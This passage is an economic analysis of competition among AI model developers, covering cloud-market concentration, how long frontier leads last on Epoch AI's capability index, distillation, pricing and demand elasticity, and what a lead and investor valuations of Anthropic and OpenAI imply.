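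The decision recommended that the CMA consider, in early 2026, investigating whether to give Amazon and Microsoft strategic market status in cloud computing. In the EU, the Data Act began to apply in September 2025. It bans charges for switching provider from January 2027, but still lets providers recover the cost of transfers for customers who use several clouds at once. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether the two companies' cloud services should face the EU's rules for digital "gatekeepers", although neither service met the usual size thresholds. The Commission aimed to finish in about a year.

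### Why cloud computing settled at a few firms

Synergy's chief analyst, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that's accelerating* (2026), says the cloud market is 15 times larger than it was a decade ago. Amazon and Microsoft were already the two largest providers then, and Google has since overtaken IBM for third place. Despite the growth, these three companies have most of the market. Sutton's theory of rising fixed costs predicts this, since each of them has kept adding data centres and services to match the others. Even a company as large as Hewlett-Packard closed its public cloud, in January 2016.

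In cloud computing, costs kept other firms out, but nothing forced the market down to one firm. A bank that rents servers from Amazon gains little when another bank does the same. Switching costs helped Amazon keep its existing customers but did not help it win new ones.

In a growing market, a company can gain share without taking customers from its rivals. Suppose a market doubles and no existing customer switches supplier. A company with 10% of the old business that wins 25% of the new business ends up with 17.5% of the total. Cloud spending has more than doubled in two years, so Google could gain share quickly even if hardly anyone left Amazon. Spending on AI models has grown faster still, which makes lock-in look weaker than it is. If growth slows, most spending will be on work that already has a supplier, and a low switching rate would then protect whichever company is ahead.

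AI has also brought new companies into the cloud market. ChannelNews reports that SpaceX and xAI together now have 3% of it, and that CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, has 2%. Much of Amazon's head start is irrelevant to a customer that only wants to train a model, because that customer doesn't need the hundreds of other services Amazon built over 20 years.

### Early leaders that lost

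Amazon is the only current leader in these markets that was also the early leader. AltaVista opened in 1995, three years before Google was founded. Yahoo, then one of the most visited sites on the web, began using Google's search results in 2000, which introduced its users to a future rival. Nokia's Symbian system ran on nearly two-thirds of the smartphones sold in 2007.

Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery's 1988 paper "First-Mover Advantages" describes how a pioneer can keep its lead through better technology, early control of scarce assets, or switching costs. Followers can copy the pioneer's work cheaply, wait until they know what customers want, or exploit a change in technology to which the pioneer responds slowly. Nokia lost to such a change because its strengths were in making phones and the competition had moved to software.

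They also point out that a company's head start has a cause, such as unusual skill, foresight or luck. If the skill lasts, the company may do well later for reasons that have little to do with timing. Anthropic's recent growth could reflect a continuing ability to build good coding models more than any benefit from having released one first.

Studies of pioneers can also overstate their success by leaving out those that failed. Suppose ten companies each pioneer a product, then five go out of business and the other five each hold 20% of their markets. A survey of existing companies would find an average share of 20%, but the average for all ten is 10%. In "Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?" (1993), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis used historical records instead of surveys to trace the pioneers in 50 product categories. They found that 47% had failed and that the average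 share was 10%, far below earlier estimates. The companies that led their markets early in the growth phase did much better, though they had entered 13 years after the pioneer on average.

The choice of comparisons for AI suffers from a similar bias. Search and smartphones come to mind because they produced some of the world's most valuable companies. Personal computers were just as important, but Compaq, Dell, HP and Lenovo took turns as the largest manufacturer and mostly earned thin margins. An analyst who compared AI with PC manufacturing would expect a lead to be worth much less.

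### How cloud companies could extend their power into AI

The three leading cloud companies invest in AI developers, supply them with computing power and resell their models. Each of these roles gives a cloud company some influence over the market for models. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by the time of the Google trial, and Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic.

A cloud company that owns shares in an AI developer has less reason to compete hard with it. Microsoft, for example, owned 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 reorganisation. With a stake of that size, a cloud company whose own models took $100 of profit from the developer would lose $27 through its shares, leaving a net gain of $73. That is still a strong incentive, so part-ownership weakens competition without removing it.

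The supply contracts are probably more important. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments of about $269 billion for computing, and its models compete directly with Google's. A supplier that ran short of chips could favour its own models. In a January 2025 report, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, an American antitrust agency, warned that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could make it harder for developers to change supplier and give cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information.

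Cloud companies that resell AI models benefit from their customers' lock-in. A bank with ten years of records on Amazon's cloud can add Claude through Amazon without new security checks or a new contract. If the bank rarely switches cloud providers, Amazon decides which models are easiest for it to buy and can charge the developer for access to the bank. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Claude, which limits what any one of them can demand, but that competition has little effect when a customer won't leave Amazon.

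Google's search index is another source of its power. A chatbot needs current web results to answer many questions accurately, and an OpenAI executive told the court that a bit more than half of what ChatGPT's users want depends on rare queries, where Google's data advantage is greatest. OpenAI asked Google for a partnership to supply such results, and Google declined. Google supplies search results to Meta and other customers, but its own Gemini app gets material that they don't. If the appeals court grants Google's request to exclude AI companies from the data sharing, Google could keep one of the inputs for a good chatbot largely to itself.

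Regulators have so far left the investments alone. The CMA reviewed Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Google's and Amazon's with Anthropic, and decided that none qualified for a full merger investigation. In the search case, the Justice Department first wanted Google to sell its AI stakes, then asked only that it report new ones. Mehta rejected that request too, because he found no connection between the investments and Google's illegal conduct.

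The investments have also increased competition. OpenAI and Anthropic needed billions of dollars before they had much revenue, and without Microsoft, Amazon and Google they might never have been able to challenge Google's own models. Synergy's chief analyst, quoted by TelecomTV, describes AI laboratories as both partners and competitors of the cloud companies. The most likely result is a market with several strong model developers, in which the cloud companies collect part of the profit whichever developer leads.

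### Scoring the four markets

Any scoring of such different markets involves judgement, particularly for AI, where businesses and consumers behave differently.

| | Search | Mobile systems | Cloud computing | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | One firm with about 90% | Two firms with nearly everything | Three firms with about 60% | Unsettled, with a few firms at the frontier |
| Fixed cost | High | High | Very high | Very high, and recurs with each generation |
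| Network effects | Medium, through data and advertisers | Very strong, through apps | Weak | Weak so far, but possible for agent platforms |
| Switching cost | Very low, but many users are inattentive | Medium | High | Low for simple API use, higher for agents and memory |
| Multi-homing | Rare | Common for developers, rare for phone owners | Possible, but costly for closely linked work | Common among large companies |
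| Speed of quality change | Slow | Fast at first, now slow | Moderate | Very fast |

AI's fixed costs resemble those of cloud computing, and its weak network effects make an outcome like that in mobile platforms unlikely for now. The biggest difference is that customers have a reason to reconsider their choice of AI model every few months, which they rarely have with a search engine or a cloud provider.

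If progress slowed, the business market would probably become more like cloud computing, with a few profitable firms whose customers rarely switch providers. The consumer market could become like search even if switching stayed free, because people who see no difference between two chatbots have little reason to replace the one that came with their phone.

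## Estimating how long a lead lasts

If customers reconsider their choice of model every few months, the value of a lead depends heavily on how often the leader changes. Public data allow an estimate in five steps:

1. Choose a measure of capability that covers every important model over the whole period.
2. List the models by release date and keep only those that beat every earlier score.
3. Count the days from each record to the next. This is the record holder's tenure.
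4. Repeat the count by company, because a company can beat its own record.
5. For each record, count the months until a follower reaches the same score.

The first step is difficult because benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best models once those models score near the maximum. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that this happens on most benchmarks within one to three years. Its Capabilities Index therefore combines more than 50 benchmarks. The method gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and predicts the share of questions a model gets right as 1/(1 + e^(–a(C – D))). It can compare two models tested on different benchmarks by using results from other models tested on both. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

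### GPT-4's year and the 17 models after it

In July 2026, Epoch AI published a count of how long each leading model held the top spot. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and no model beat it until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, 352 days later. Seventeen models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, had taken the top spot by June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 held it the longest, for 98 days.

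The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as having "changed hands 17 times", but OpenAI often replaced itself. A later table from Epoch AI gives the company behind each record. The July analysis still had GPT-5.5 Pro on top, so its 17 models differ slightly from the 17 in this table, which end with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In eight of the 17 cases, OpenAI beat its own record. The other nine changes moved the lead to a different company:

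| Company on top | From | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 194 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | – |

The median company tenure in the lead is 78 days, compared with 48 for a single model. Even the 78-day median makes the lead look less stable than it was, because long tenures cover more of the calendar than short ones. OpenAI led for 662 of the 831 days before Fable 5, or 80% of the time. On 71% of days, the leading company was in a run that lasted about six months or more.

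Several changes in the lead also depend on tiny margins. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, although the uncertainty in each score is several points. When Fable 5 came out, ProPakistani reported that it led GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead in the data for Epoch's July analysis, but Fable 5 leads by 0.8 in the later table.

If a new leader has to win by at least two points, which is about seven weeks of average progress, only two changes of company remain. OpenAI led for 980 days without a break until Google overtook it in November 2025, and OpenAI retook the lead 23 days later. The threshold is arbitrary, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro missed it by 0.04 points, but a customer is unlikely to notice a much smaller lead.

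The lead has probably kept changing since June. Globaïa, a data-visualisation group, counts 12 changes of lead between laboratories in newer Epoch data, where the top score is 174. But a major release doesn't always take the lead. By mid-November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models had reached only second place on a rival index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models.

### How long followers take

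A model's tenure ends when any model sets a new record, even one from the same company, but a customer who wants another supplier has to wait for a different company to reach the same level. In Epoch's table, rivals took a median of 90 days to match the records set between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-5.5 Pro. They matched Gemini 2.5 Pro fastest, in 22 days, and took longest to match OpenAI's o3, at 216 days.

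Open-weight models take longer to catch up. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points, since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and seven points.

The four months look too short for a gap of eight points. At 14 points a year, eight points is nearly seven months of progress. The frontier moved faster in the winter of 2025–26, at about 18 points a year, but even at that pace the gap would be more than five months.

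The lag is also longer when measured by how long each record stood before an open-weight model matched it. Open-weight models took 16 months to match GPT-4's score. For the ten records from o1-mini to GPT-5.3 Codex, the median was about seven months, with nine months for o3 and eight for GPT-5.

Estimates of how long a lead lasts depend on how the lag is measured. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the earliest date on which a closed model had scored at least as high. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3 on Epoch's index. The first closed model to score at least that high was GPT-5.4 Pro, 4.4 months earlier. But GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6, so Kimi K3 hadn't caught up with it. The most recent record that Kimi K3 did match was 5.3 months old. Because the frontier advances in jumps, yaroslavvb's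 method gives the shortest lag that fits the data.

The choice of test affects the estimate just as much. By that same method, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index and 6.9 months behind on Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow furniture assembly from photographs.

A lead therefore runs out in stages. A rival laboratory typically offers the same capability after about three months, and an open-weight model does so after four to eight months. Any company with enough chips can then sell access to the open-weight model. According to Epoch AI, a model of similar quality can run on a consumer graphics card within about a year. An analyst valuing a lead should use the three-month figure for profit that depends on beating other laboratories, and the four-to-eight-month figure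 for profit that depends on having no cheap substitute.

### How followers catch up

Followers learn from what leaders publish, and sometimes from a release alone. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, it kept most of the training method secret, but rivals learned from the release that training a model to reason at length before answering was worthwhile. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1-mini's score 130 days later. DeepSeek published the model's weights and a description of its method, so other developers had less to work out themselves.

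Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change companies. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its best version was 11.6 points below the record. That summer Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals for a new laboratory. A year after Llama 4, the laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, was six points below the record. Meta was also spending heavily on chips, so the new staff may explain only part of the narrower gap.

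Shared suppliers make it hard to keep an advantage in hardware. Nvidia sells the same generation of chips to every large developer, so a leader that buys first is ahead only until its rivals' orders arrive. In July 2025, two years after its founding, xAI used a very large cluster of Nvidia chips to train Grok 4, which came within a point of the record. But having plenty of chips didn't keep xAI close to the frontier, and a year later Grok 4.5 was 8.6 points behind.

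Distillation may be the cheapest way to catch up, but the 5–7% of revenue that Anthropic attributes to rule-breaking customers doesn't show how much distillation happens. Mint thinks some of those customers were probably rival laboratories, but the figure covers every kind of violation, so the share due to distillation could be large or tiny. The figure also leaves out customers whom Anthropic didn't catch.

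Revenue is a poor measure of distillation because the data cost so little. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange used 5,000 tokens at $20 per million, they would have cost about $1.6 million in total, less than 0.1% of the roughly $2 billion in revenue from rule-breakers. Neither number measures how many months the followers saved. Anthropic also has a reason to attribute its rivals' progress to copying.

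Leaders can make distillation harder. Fable 5 has filters that redirect suspected attempts, along with some questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic estimated that redirects would affect fewer than 5% of sessions, but The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis saw them in about 8% of its test tasks. Some of those tasks were ordinary science questions, so the filters also make the product worse for legitimate customers.

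### How quickly a model ages

Yeni Şafak and OnlyCFO both report the prospectus figure that over 80% of quarterly revenue came from models less than six months old. Anthropic's growth explains most of that share, so the figure is weak evidence that a model loses most of its value within six months.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $17 billion in the third. If customers had kept spending the same amount on the old models and only the additional spending had gone to new ones, the new models would still have earned 72% of third-quarter revenue. They earned 80% because spending on the old models fell 28% from its first-quarter level. With the same 28% fall but total revenue growth of only 10% over the two quarters, new models would have earned about 35% of revenue.

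Anthropic's release schedule also affects the 80% figure. It released new versions of Opus in February, April, May and July 2026, six to ten weeks apart. A customer that moved from one version to the next counts towards the 80%, even if no rival had anything better. The figure is good evidence that Anthropic replaces its own models quickly, but it doesn't show how much revenue Anthropic would have lost by releasing nothing for six months, since some customers would have kept using the version they had.

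### Two predictions from 2023

In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a document for investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The next month, a memo leaked in which a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, or lasting protection against competitors, and that open-source developers would outcompete both.

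Anthropic's own success is evidence against a strict reading of its forecast. OpenAI held the record for 320 days of 2025 and Google for the other 45. Anthropic took the lead in June 2026, even though it hadn't held the record since September 2024.

Anthropic's forecast fits the evidence better as a claim about a group of companies than about a single one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set every record since GPT-4, while xAI and Meta have come close but set none, despite having some of the largest budgets in the world. The main test will come after 2026, when outsiders may have to catch up with leaders that use AI to speed up their own research. Anthropic was trying to raise billions of dollars when it made the forecast, so it had a strong incentive to tell investors that this was their last chance.

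Competitors have quickly matched any fixed level of capability, as the Google memo predicted, but no open-weight model has ever topped Epoch's index. Meta's Llama 3.1 came within about one point of the top in July 2024, before OpenAI's reasoning models opened a new gap, and Kimi K3 was about five points behind two years later. The memo also predicted that imitation would eliminate the lead, but the leaders have so far kept finding new improvements.

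### What the index leaves out

Epoch dates each model from its release, but a company can have a better model months earlier. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. If o3 is dated from its announcement, it was ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro before Google released that model, so Google's 22 days in the lead disappear. OpenAI's lead then lasts 432 days, from September 2024 to November 2025, which is longer than GPT-4's lead. The released o3 differed somewhat from the announced version, so the 432-day figure may overstate the lead.

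Anthropic may have been ahead before June 2026 for the same reason. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, when selected partners were already using it to find software vulnerabilities. Epoch lists the model without a score. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, outsiders also couldn't test the later Mythos 5, which shares its base model with Fable 5. A developer earns little from the public with an unreleased model but can use it for research.

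Benchmarks near their ceiling also understate leads. In Epoch's formula, a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty gets 50% right. If the benchmark's slope, a, is 1, one more unit of ability raises the score to 73%. For a model already at 98%, the same improvement adds only about one percentage point, which a few badly written questions could conceal. Epoch keeps adding harder benchmarks, but a new model's position is least certain when few existing tests are still hard for it.

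An average can also hide a large lead on hard tasks. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 solved 88% of the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark and GPT-5.5 about 75%, so Fable 5 failed on about half as many problems. On Epoch's index, Fable 5 was only 3.8 points ahead, or about three months of average progress. A company that needs help with research mathematics might consider Fable 5's lead much larger than the index suggests.

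The index is also a poor guide to which company is winning customers. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in Menlo's API estimates by mid-2025 and in total revenue in the second quarter of 2026, yet OpenAI topped the index for most of that time. Fable 5 then held the top spot throughout July, in a quarter when Anthropic's growth slowed sharply. The reasons thezvi gives include problems with Fable 5's data-retention rules and users' dislike of three recent Opus models, neither of which affects benchmark scores. Repeating the count with tests of the work customers pay for, especially coding, would give a better estimate of how long a commercial lead lasts.

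## Estimating what a lead earns

One can estimate the value of a lead from how long it lasts, the leader's extra profit, and the share the leader keeps afterwards.

### A formula for the value of a lead

Let D be the extra monthly profit a company makes by being first instead of second. Let r be the monthly discount rate, and d the monthly chance that a rival overtakes the company. If d stays constant, the company still leads after t months with probability e^(–dt), and a dollar earned then is worth e^(–rt) today. Adding up D × e^(–(r + d)t) over all future time gives the lead's expected value today, D/(r + d).

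Some customers may stay after the lead is gone. Suppose their business preserves a share k of D for good. From the day a rival takes over, that profit is worth kD/r. Allowing for the uncertain wait until that day multiplies it by d/(r + d). The value of the lead is the sum of the two parts:

D/(r + d) + kDd/(r(r + d))

This illustration uses D = $1 billion and r = 1% a month, or about 13% a year. Neither number is an estimate for a real company. A median lead of seven weeks, or 1.6 months, gives d = ln 2/1.6, or about 0.43 a month.

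| Median length of lead | Value if the company keeps nothing | Value if it keeps a tenth of D for good |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | $2.3 billion | $12 billion |
| 90 days | $4.1 billion | $14 billion |
| One year | $15 billion | $23 billion |
| Permanent | $100 billion | $100 billion |

The median model led Epoch AI's index for seven weeks, but the 90 days that rivals typically took to match a record are a better guide to a company's lead.

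For short leads, k matters more than any other factor. With a seven-week lead, keeping 2.3% of D permanently is worth as much as the lead itself. But few customers stay permanently. If the retained profit shrank by 5% a month, keeping a tenth of D would add $1.6 billion to the value of a seven-week lead, compared with $9.8 billion if it never shrank.

### What buyers pay for a better model

The extra profit comes from charging a higher price or selling more. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on both. It combines prices and token counts for about 650 models on OpenRouter, the marketplace in Fradkin's earlier study, with records of firms' use of models on Microsoft's Azure cloud from July 2023 to June 2025. Three of the four authors work for Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to models.

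In a regression of price on capability, each extra point on the Artificial Analysis index, which is scored out of 100, goes with a price about 4% higher. GPT-4 scored 24 in March 2023 and the best model in December 2025 scored just over 70, so the frontier rose by about 1.4 points a month. A three-month lead is therefore about four points, which goes with a price about 17% higher. With different controls added to the regression, the estimate ranges from 12% to 23%. Some of this premium may cover higher running costs.

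The price gap between open-weight and closed models is far larger, with open-weight models costing about 90% less than closed models with the same score. A later version of the paper, which Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, gives the same figure. More than 20 hosts sell access to some popular open-weight models, which should push the price towards the cost of serving customers. The 90% gap fits Anthropic's accounts, in which serving customers took 15 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026.

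This premium is the price difference between models with equal scores, so it isn't a reward for leading. It could reflect trust, privacy, customer support or abilities that the index doesn't measure. The second-ranked closed developer earns it too, so including the premium in D would overstate the value of being first.

Developers of closed models rarely changed a model's price after launch, and new versions often cost the same as old ones. So in 2025, a better model mostly brought its developer more sales rather than a higher price.

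Anthropic tried a higher price with Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* puts the price at roughly $10 per million tokens, twice that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramp considered Fable 5 the best model ever sold, but over a month it made up only 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending. Ramp concludes that the extra performance wasn't worth the price. Some customers also objected to Fable 5's data-retention rules, so price may not be the only reason for its low share.

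Most work doesn't require the best model. In December 2025, nine out of ten tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored about 60 or less. Programmers chose models averaging 51, while people translating text chose models averaging 32. But the median score rose from 30 to 44 during the year. The 2026 version of the paper, as quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, argues that firms responded to falling prices by buying better models. Semafor's *View* suggests that a 10–20% performance edge is worth paying for at fast-moving companies, but perhaps not at older, slower ones.

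The most popular models also changed quickly. The top ten on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of its traffic, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led in tokens at some point that year. OpenAI never did, although it held the record on Epoch AI's capability index for most of the year. xAI took the lead with Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap, fast coding model that scored far below the top of that index. But OpenRouter's data probably understate OpenAI's popularity, because many customers buy from OpenAI directly.

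### How sales respond to price

D also depends on how many customers the leader would lose by charging more. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is above one, cutting the price raises revenue. The AI industry hopes for a market-wide version of this, often called the Jevons paradox, in which cheaper tokens raise total spending.

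Demirer and colleagues compared hosts that sold the same open-weight model at different prices on the same day, which holds model quality constant. They estimate a price elasticity of 1.11, with a margin of error of about 0.4. At that elasticity, a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more.

An elasticity of 1.11 is surprisingly low for identical products. In the Bertrand model, the cheapest host would win every customer. A seller facing this elasticity would make the most profit by charging ten times its cost, which no host of a freely available model could do for long. Customers probably respond more to price over several months than from day to day.

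*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff at OpenRouter and a16z, gives a much lower figure. It analysed more than 100 trillion tokens and found that a price 10% lower goes with only 0.5–0.7% more use, an elasticity of 0.05–0.07. Taken literally, this means a developer could raise its price tenfold and lose only about 13% of its sales.

The figure is so low because it comes from a line fitted to the prices and sales of different models. Suppose a $10 model is much better than a $1 model and the two sell the same number of tokens. The line between them is flat, which makes price look irrelevant, but the $10 model would sell far more if it cost $1. Demirer and colleagues show the same bias in their own data, where their estimate falls from 1.11 to 0.55 when they don't control for which model a customer is buying.

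Neither study estimates how many customers a leader would lose to a rival's model if it raised its price, which is what the leader would most like to know. The 1.11 estimate is probably too high for this case, because two hosts of the same model are closer substitutes than Claude and GPT. Demand should respond even less when every seller cuts prices at once, which is why Demirer and colleagues doubt that the Jevons paradox holds in the short run.

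Recent spending data support that doubt. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that the average price per million tokens fell 21% in a month and that AI spending rose 1.65% in October. If both figures cover the same purchases, customers bought about 29% more tokens. If its cost per token stayed the same, a developer that had taken in $100 and spent $15 serving customers would now take in $101.65 and spend $19.30, so its gross profit would drop from $85 to about $82.

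### Anthropic and OpenAI in Ramp's monthly data

If model quality determined sales, market share should move when the best model changes. Ramp's index of the businesses that pay each developer provides a monthly test of this.

| Month in 2026 | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | 2.1 |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | 2.9 |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | 3.8 |
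| August | 43.6% | 39.5% | 4.1 |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% | 3.2 |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 4.2 |

Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* gives the April figures, and its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* gives those for September. The June and August figures follow from Ramp's reported monthly changes. Each company appears to have gained seven or eight points between April and June, yet the share of businesses paying for any AI rose by only about four points between April and July. Ramp may have revised its data, so it is safer to compare the later months with each other.

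By August, OpenAI had regained customers but hadn't narrowed the gap. The gap narrowed in September, soon after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, but widened again in October.

Model quality explains little of Anthropic's rise to first place. OpenAI led Epoch AI's index throughout April, when Anthropic gained 3.8 points in Ramp's data. Ramp also wrote that Claude "has gotten worse", with frequent outages and usage limits, and that OpenAI's Codex did the same tasks more cheaply. Businesses may have been acting on opinions of Claude Code formed months earlier. Fable 5 took the top of the index in June, but Anthropic's customer growth had slowed to almost nothing by August.

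A company can also gain more customers than a rival while spending on its products grows more slowly. In October, Anthropic gained 1.1 points in paying businesses and OpenAI gained none, but Kharazian reports that token spending rose by 2.1% at OpenAI and only 0.5% at Anthropic.

Ramp's data also miss much of Anthropic's growth. Anthropic's run rate rose by 14% in October. Foreign customers, large companies and sales through cloud providers could account for much of the growth missing from Ramp's data.

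Ramp has interests on both sides. It sells software for managing token spending, which is easier to sell when companies worry about their AI bills. It also shares many investors with Anthropic, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026).

### How much survives after a rival catches up

Aubakirova and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on k by tracking groups of users who started with a model in the same month. About 40% of those who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active five months later, a far higher share than among those who started later. They argue that customers stay with the first model that solves their problem, which they call the "Glass Slipper" effect.

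If a rival overtook the leader and the leader's extra profit then faded at that rate, about 17% a month, the seven-week lead in the illustration would be worth $7.3 billion instead of $2.3 billion. The larger figure is probably too high, because it counts a user who returns once a month as a customer who spends as much as before.

The loyalty may also have little to do with a general capability lead. Claude 4 Sonnet never led Epoch AI's index, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had lost first place two months before its loyal users arrived. The study's most extreme example, GPT-4o mini, was a small, cheap model. These customers probably stayed because their model suited a particular task at a particular price.

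Many businesses already pay a second supplier, which makes it easier to leave the first. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52% of businesses that use Anthropic or OpenAI use both. Combined with the April figures, that means about two-thirds of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. Ramp also reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier.

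Firms on Azure seem to have been more loyal to a single model. By mid-2025 about half of them used several models, up from a quarter two years earlier, but most of those firms still did more than 90% of their work with one. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms were mostly experimenting with the others. The data provide little evidence about loyalty to one developer over another, because OpenAI made the only widely used models on Azure at the time.

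Contracts don't seem to preserve much profit either. Businesses have told Kharazian that customers have the stronger negotiating position and rarely commit to spending more than usual, and that developers offer them discounts.

### A rough estimate for Anthropic

These figures allow a very rough estimate of D for a company the size of Anthropic, which had revenue of about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. According to Kharazian, frontier models take about 70% of spending. If a three-month lead raised the price of those models by 17%, the premium would be worth about $0.6 billion a month.

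The leader also sells more. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that spending on Anthropic's tokens through Ramp fell by 13% in September, the month of Astra's release. If revenue fell by the same share across all of Anthropic's business, the company would lose $0.7 billion a month, or about $0.6 billion after subtracting the saved cost of serving customers.

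Together, these make D about $1.2 billion a month. The true figure could easily be half or double that, because the premium is based on 2025 list prices and the lost sales are based on a single month in which prices were also falling. At that rate, a 90-day lead is worth $5 billion if the profit stops as soon as a rival catches up, or $11 billion if it fades by 17% a month.

Even $11 billion is less than 1% of the $1.5 trillion valuation at which Anthropic went public. The two figures measure different things, because the valuation covers the whole company, including what it would earn in second place. But a single lead of ordinary length is a tiny part of what investors are paying for.

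### What investors' valuations assume

Growth barely affects the value of a short lead. If D grew by 0.5% a month, a seven-week lead would still be worth $2.3 billion, but a permanent one would be worth $200 billion instead of $100 billion. High valuations therefore depend on profits many years away.

Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, works backwards from the prices investors paid to the revenue that would justify them. The main equation, slightly simplified, is:

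V = sum over years 1 to 10 of R(t)m(t)/(1 + r)^t + R(10)m(10)(1 + g)/((r – g)(1 + r)^10)

V is the value of the company, R(t) is revenue in year t, and m(t) is the share of revenue left as cash after all costs, taxes and investment. The discount rate r is now annual, and g is the growth rate after year ten. The first term covers the first ten years and the second covers all later years.

Peterson used investors' valuations of OpenAI ($852 billion in March 2026) and Anthropic ($965 billion in May). OpenAI's revenue starts at $24 billion and Anthropic's at $47 billion, and each grows at a steady rate. The cash margin starts at –10%, and growth after year ten is 2%.

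| | Demanding case | Generous case |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 15% | 10% |
| Cash margin in year ten | 25% | 40% |
| OpenAI's required revenue in year ten | $1.32 trillion | $347 billion |
| Anthropic's required revenue in year ten | $1.47 trillion | $386 billion |
| Combined | $2.79 trillion | $733 billion |

About three-quarters of the value in the demanding case comes from cash earned after year ten. The equation gives a share nearer 80% in the generous case. If investors counted only half of that later cash, the required revenue in the demanding case would rise by about 63%. Doubling starting revenue lowers the requirement by only 2–3%.

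Valuations have since risen. Freedom Bunker, citing the *Financial Times*, says OpenAI is struggling to raise money at $1.25 trillion. With that figure and $1.5 trillion for Anthropic, the equation requires combined revenue of about $4.3 trillion in the demanding case and $1.1 trillion in the generous one.

Subscriptions alone can't bring in that much. Peterson calculates that 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business seats would earn OpenAI $52.8 billion a year. At the March valuation, the company would need another $295 billion from API sales in the generous case, or $1.27 trillion in the demanding one.

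Agents that work around the clock might create that much demand, but Ramp hasn't found many yet. According to Freedom Bunker, the share of business token use that falls on Sunday dropped from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to Sunday's share of ordinary card payments, so employees probably still start most of the work.

Peterson's calculation doesn't show what investors believe, since they might expect income from other businesses or be overpaying. Comparing Anthropic's valuation with OpenAI's is more informative. If investors were sure that Anthropic had won a winner-take-all market, OpenAI would be worth very little, yet its proposed valuation is more than 80% of Anthropic's. Investors must either expect several companies to do well or be unsure which one will win. An investor who gave each company a 50% chance of winning a $2.5 trillion prize would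 value each at $1.25 trillion, as would an investor who expected both to be worth that much.

### Why other companies may take the profit

A leading model could create enormous value for its users without earning its developer much. The economist David Teece explained why in his 1986 paper "Profiting from Technological Innovation". An inventor needs complementary assets, such as factories, a sales force or distribution, to turn an invention into a product. If rivals can easily copy the invention and the assets are scarce, the owners of those assets get most of the profit.

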